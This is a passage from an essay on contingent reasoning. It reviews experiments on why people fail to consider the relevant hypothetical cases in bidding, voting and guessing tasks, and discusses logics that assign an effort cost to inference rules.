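The contingent form identifies the case where the choice matters and also makes the participant choose as if she were in that case. To separate these effects, Esponda and Vespa gave 71 other people the Ellsberg and election problems, pointed out that their choice could matter only in one case, and otherwise left the problems unchanged. Mistakes fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the result is consistent with the earlier study, in which hints also failed. Knowing which case to consider seems much less useful than reasoning from within it.

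Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, divide contingent thinking further into updating a belief on information that has not yet arrived and comparing several pieces of information that might arrive. In another version of the paper, Aina and colleagues link people's difficulties with these tasks to a tendency to treat a signal as less informative while it is hypothetical, and to asymmetry between possible signals, which makes them harder to compare. Both difficulties could also affect how people choose what to think about, because estimating the value of a line of thought means imagining results they have not yet reached.

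### One uncertain firm or two certain ones

Uncertainty itself may make the relevant cases harder to consider. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) tested this in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* by turning a problem about one firm of unknown value into a problem about two firms of known value.

In the uncertain version, a firm is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 points. The participant makes a bid, and she buys the firm if her bid is at least its value. She then pays her bid and receives one and a half times the firm's value. In the certain version, there are two firms, one worth 20 and one worth 120, and her single bid applies to both. Only two bids are worth considering:

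| Bid | Profit from the firm worth 20 | Profit from the firm worth 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 120 | −90 | 60 | −30 |

The experimenters doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version, so its average profit equals the total in the certain version. In both versions, a participant has to work out the same four profits, and a bid of 20 does better unless she is very fond of risk.

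The online experiment had 188 participants in the uncertain version, where one firm had two possible values, and 183 in the certain version, where two firms each had a known value. Everyone played 20 rounds in which the lower bid was best, then five in which the two values were so close that the higher bid was best. Participants counted as successful if they made the best bid in the last five rounds of the first part and in all five rounds of the second, so always bidding low was not enough. The success rate was 41.5 per cent with two certain firms and 19.7 per cent with one uncertain firm.

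When other participants bid for a single firm of known value, 62.6 per cent consistently made the best bid. The success rate was about 43 percentage points lower in the uncertain version, and roughly half of that drop already appeared in the certain version. The experimenters attribute this half to having to consider two values at once, and the rest to uncertainty. They also repeated the main comparison with 428 people who had practised on single firms, and found success rates of 47.2 per cent in the certain version and 27.8 per cent in the uncertain one.

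A taste for gambling does not appear to explain why some people bid high in the uncertain version. When Martínez-Marquina and colleagues offered everyone the same gambles as plain lotteries, about 70 per cent never chose a risky one, and allowing for these choices left the difference between the two versions almost unchanged. In the rounds with close values, where no taste for risk could justify the low bid, 65 per cent always bid correctly in the certain version, compared with 47.9 per cent in the uncertain one.

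To find out what participants had been thinking about, the experimenters paid them to write advice for a future player. In the certain version, 52.5 per cent mentioned all four outcomes, against 26.6 per cent in the uncertain version. The success rates differed sharply between people who mentioned all four and people who didn't:

| | Success if all four outcomes mentioned | Success otherwise |
|---|---|---|
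| One uncertain firm | 52.0% | 8.0% |
| Two certain firms | 64.6% | 16.1% |

If people in the uncertain version had mentioned all four outcomes as often as those in the certain version, and succeeded at the rates in the first row, their overall success rate would have been about 31 per cent instead of 19.7, closing about half of the gap. This evidence is only a correlation, since people who solved the problem for some other reason may also describe it more fully. Almost half of those who mentioned every outcome of the uncertain problem still failed to solve it. They seem to have considered the right cases but made a mistake elsewhere.

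Other participants noticed only part of the problem. About 13 per cent in the uncertain version stressed the large gain from buying the valuable firm and did not mention the other outcomes they needed to compare. They tended to bid high, yet 62.5 per cent of them chose the safe option when they saw the equivalent lotteries. Their bids therefore probably reflected what came to mind more than their preferences.

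Advice had very different effects in the two versions. New participants read five pieces of advice before they began, and nearly all in each version saw at least one that mentioned all four outcomes. Of the 40 people with two certain firms, 72.5 per cent then succeeded, compared with only 24.4 per cent of the 41 with one uncertain firm. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues treat this comparison as speculative, partly because the advice was better in the certain version. Still, the uncertain version gives another example of people who could read about the relevant outcomes but did not benefit much.

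The effect was smaller in a guessing game with 533 other participants. The game had ten boxes, for example six green and four red, and the best strategy was always to guess the more common colour. When each guess counted for all ten boxes instead of one box drawn at random, the share of people who followed this strategy rose by about ten percentage points.

Limited capacity does not easily explain all of these results. In Akerlof and colleagues' theory, Mr. Green notices all the facts about his tax but can't combine enough of them at once. Akerlof and colleagues cite George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind and Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four. Such a limit could explain why two firms are harder than one, but it less easily explains why one uncertain firm is harder than two certain ones, since both versions involve the same four profits. Keeping track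 of the uncertainty may also use capacity, but the experiment did not measure that.

### What a single rule costs

The mistakes in these experiments come from several steps together, but logics that deduct resources for each inference need a separate amount for every rule. Solaki cites work by Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues, by Lance Rips, and by Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen for the claim that modus tollens is harder than modus ponens. These researchers infer this from people's worse performance with modus tollens.

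This supports treating modus tollens as taking more effort than modus ponens, but it doesn't support any particular pair of numbers. Success rates also don't measure effort exactly. Suppose someone knows that if Ann is in, her light is on, and sees that the light is off. If they still can't tell that Ann is out after thinking for an hour, they weren't short of time. They may lack modus tollens as a rule, or they may have to reach the conclusion indirectly, by supposing that Ann is in and noticing that the light would then be on. In the second case, the extra difficulty comes from making a supposition, as it did for the voters.

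Assigning a single level of effort to each rule may be too simple. Solaki notes that the difficulty of applying a rule also depends on the complexity of the sentences involved, in a way psychologists have yet to determine. She suggests that pupil size and eye movements could help measure the effort. Akerlof and colleagues describe a more direct measurement by the economist Ryan Oprea, who found that a rule takes more effort to carry out as the number of elements a person has to track at once increases. Oprea's rules are procedures for acting, not rules of inference, so his results support the general idea that following a rule takes effort but don't supply the effort values required in Solaki's logic.

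### Whether more thought was worth it

Some participants may have been able to find the answer but chosen not to try. This would have been understandable in the 2012 voting experiment. Someone who always voted for the more common colour could have gained only about 60 cents on average over the first 45 rounds by switching to the right strategy, because only seven of those rounds counted for payment and her vote seldom mattered.

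Esponda and Vespa argue that low stakes can't explain the mistakes, because people who saw the computers' votes first also had plenty of evidence that their own vote seldom mattered, and most of them still voted correctly. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because seeing the votes makes thinking more valuable as well as easier. In a round that counts for payment, a participant who sees that the computers disagree is certain to gain $2 by voting correctly. If she has to vote without seeing their votes, with seven red balls in the jar and computers that recognise a blue ball 90 per cent of the time, voting correctly gains her only 11 cents on average.

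The 2023 election experiment is better evidence against the idea that people were saving effort. Voting White instead of Black cost a participant $1.50 on average, in a session of about half an hour that paid $9.50, and most people still voted White. But a participant can respond only to the stakes as she sees them. If she fails to consider the right case, she may think White is the better vote because most of the balls are white. She then has no obvious reason to think further, just as Watson has little reason to examine a sentence he is already fairly sure is true.

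A more direct test would raise the prize and keep the wording the same. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues came close to this. They paid one cent a point in some parts of their experiment and three cents in others, and found no sign that the lower rate affected behaviour. But the parts also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak. Esponda and Vespa think people are more likely to be unable than unwilling to imagine themselves in a hypothetical situation, but they acknowledge that the mistakes might still be a sensible response to the effort it takes.
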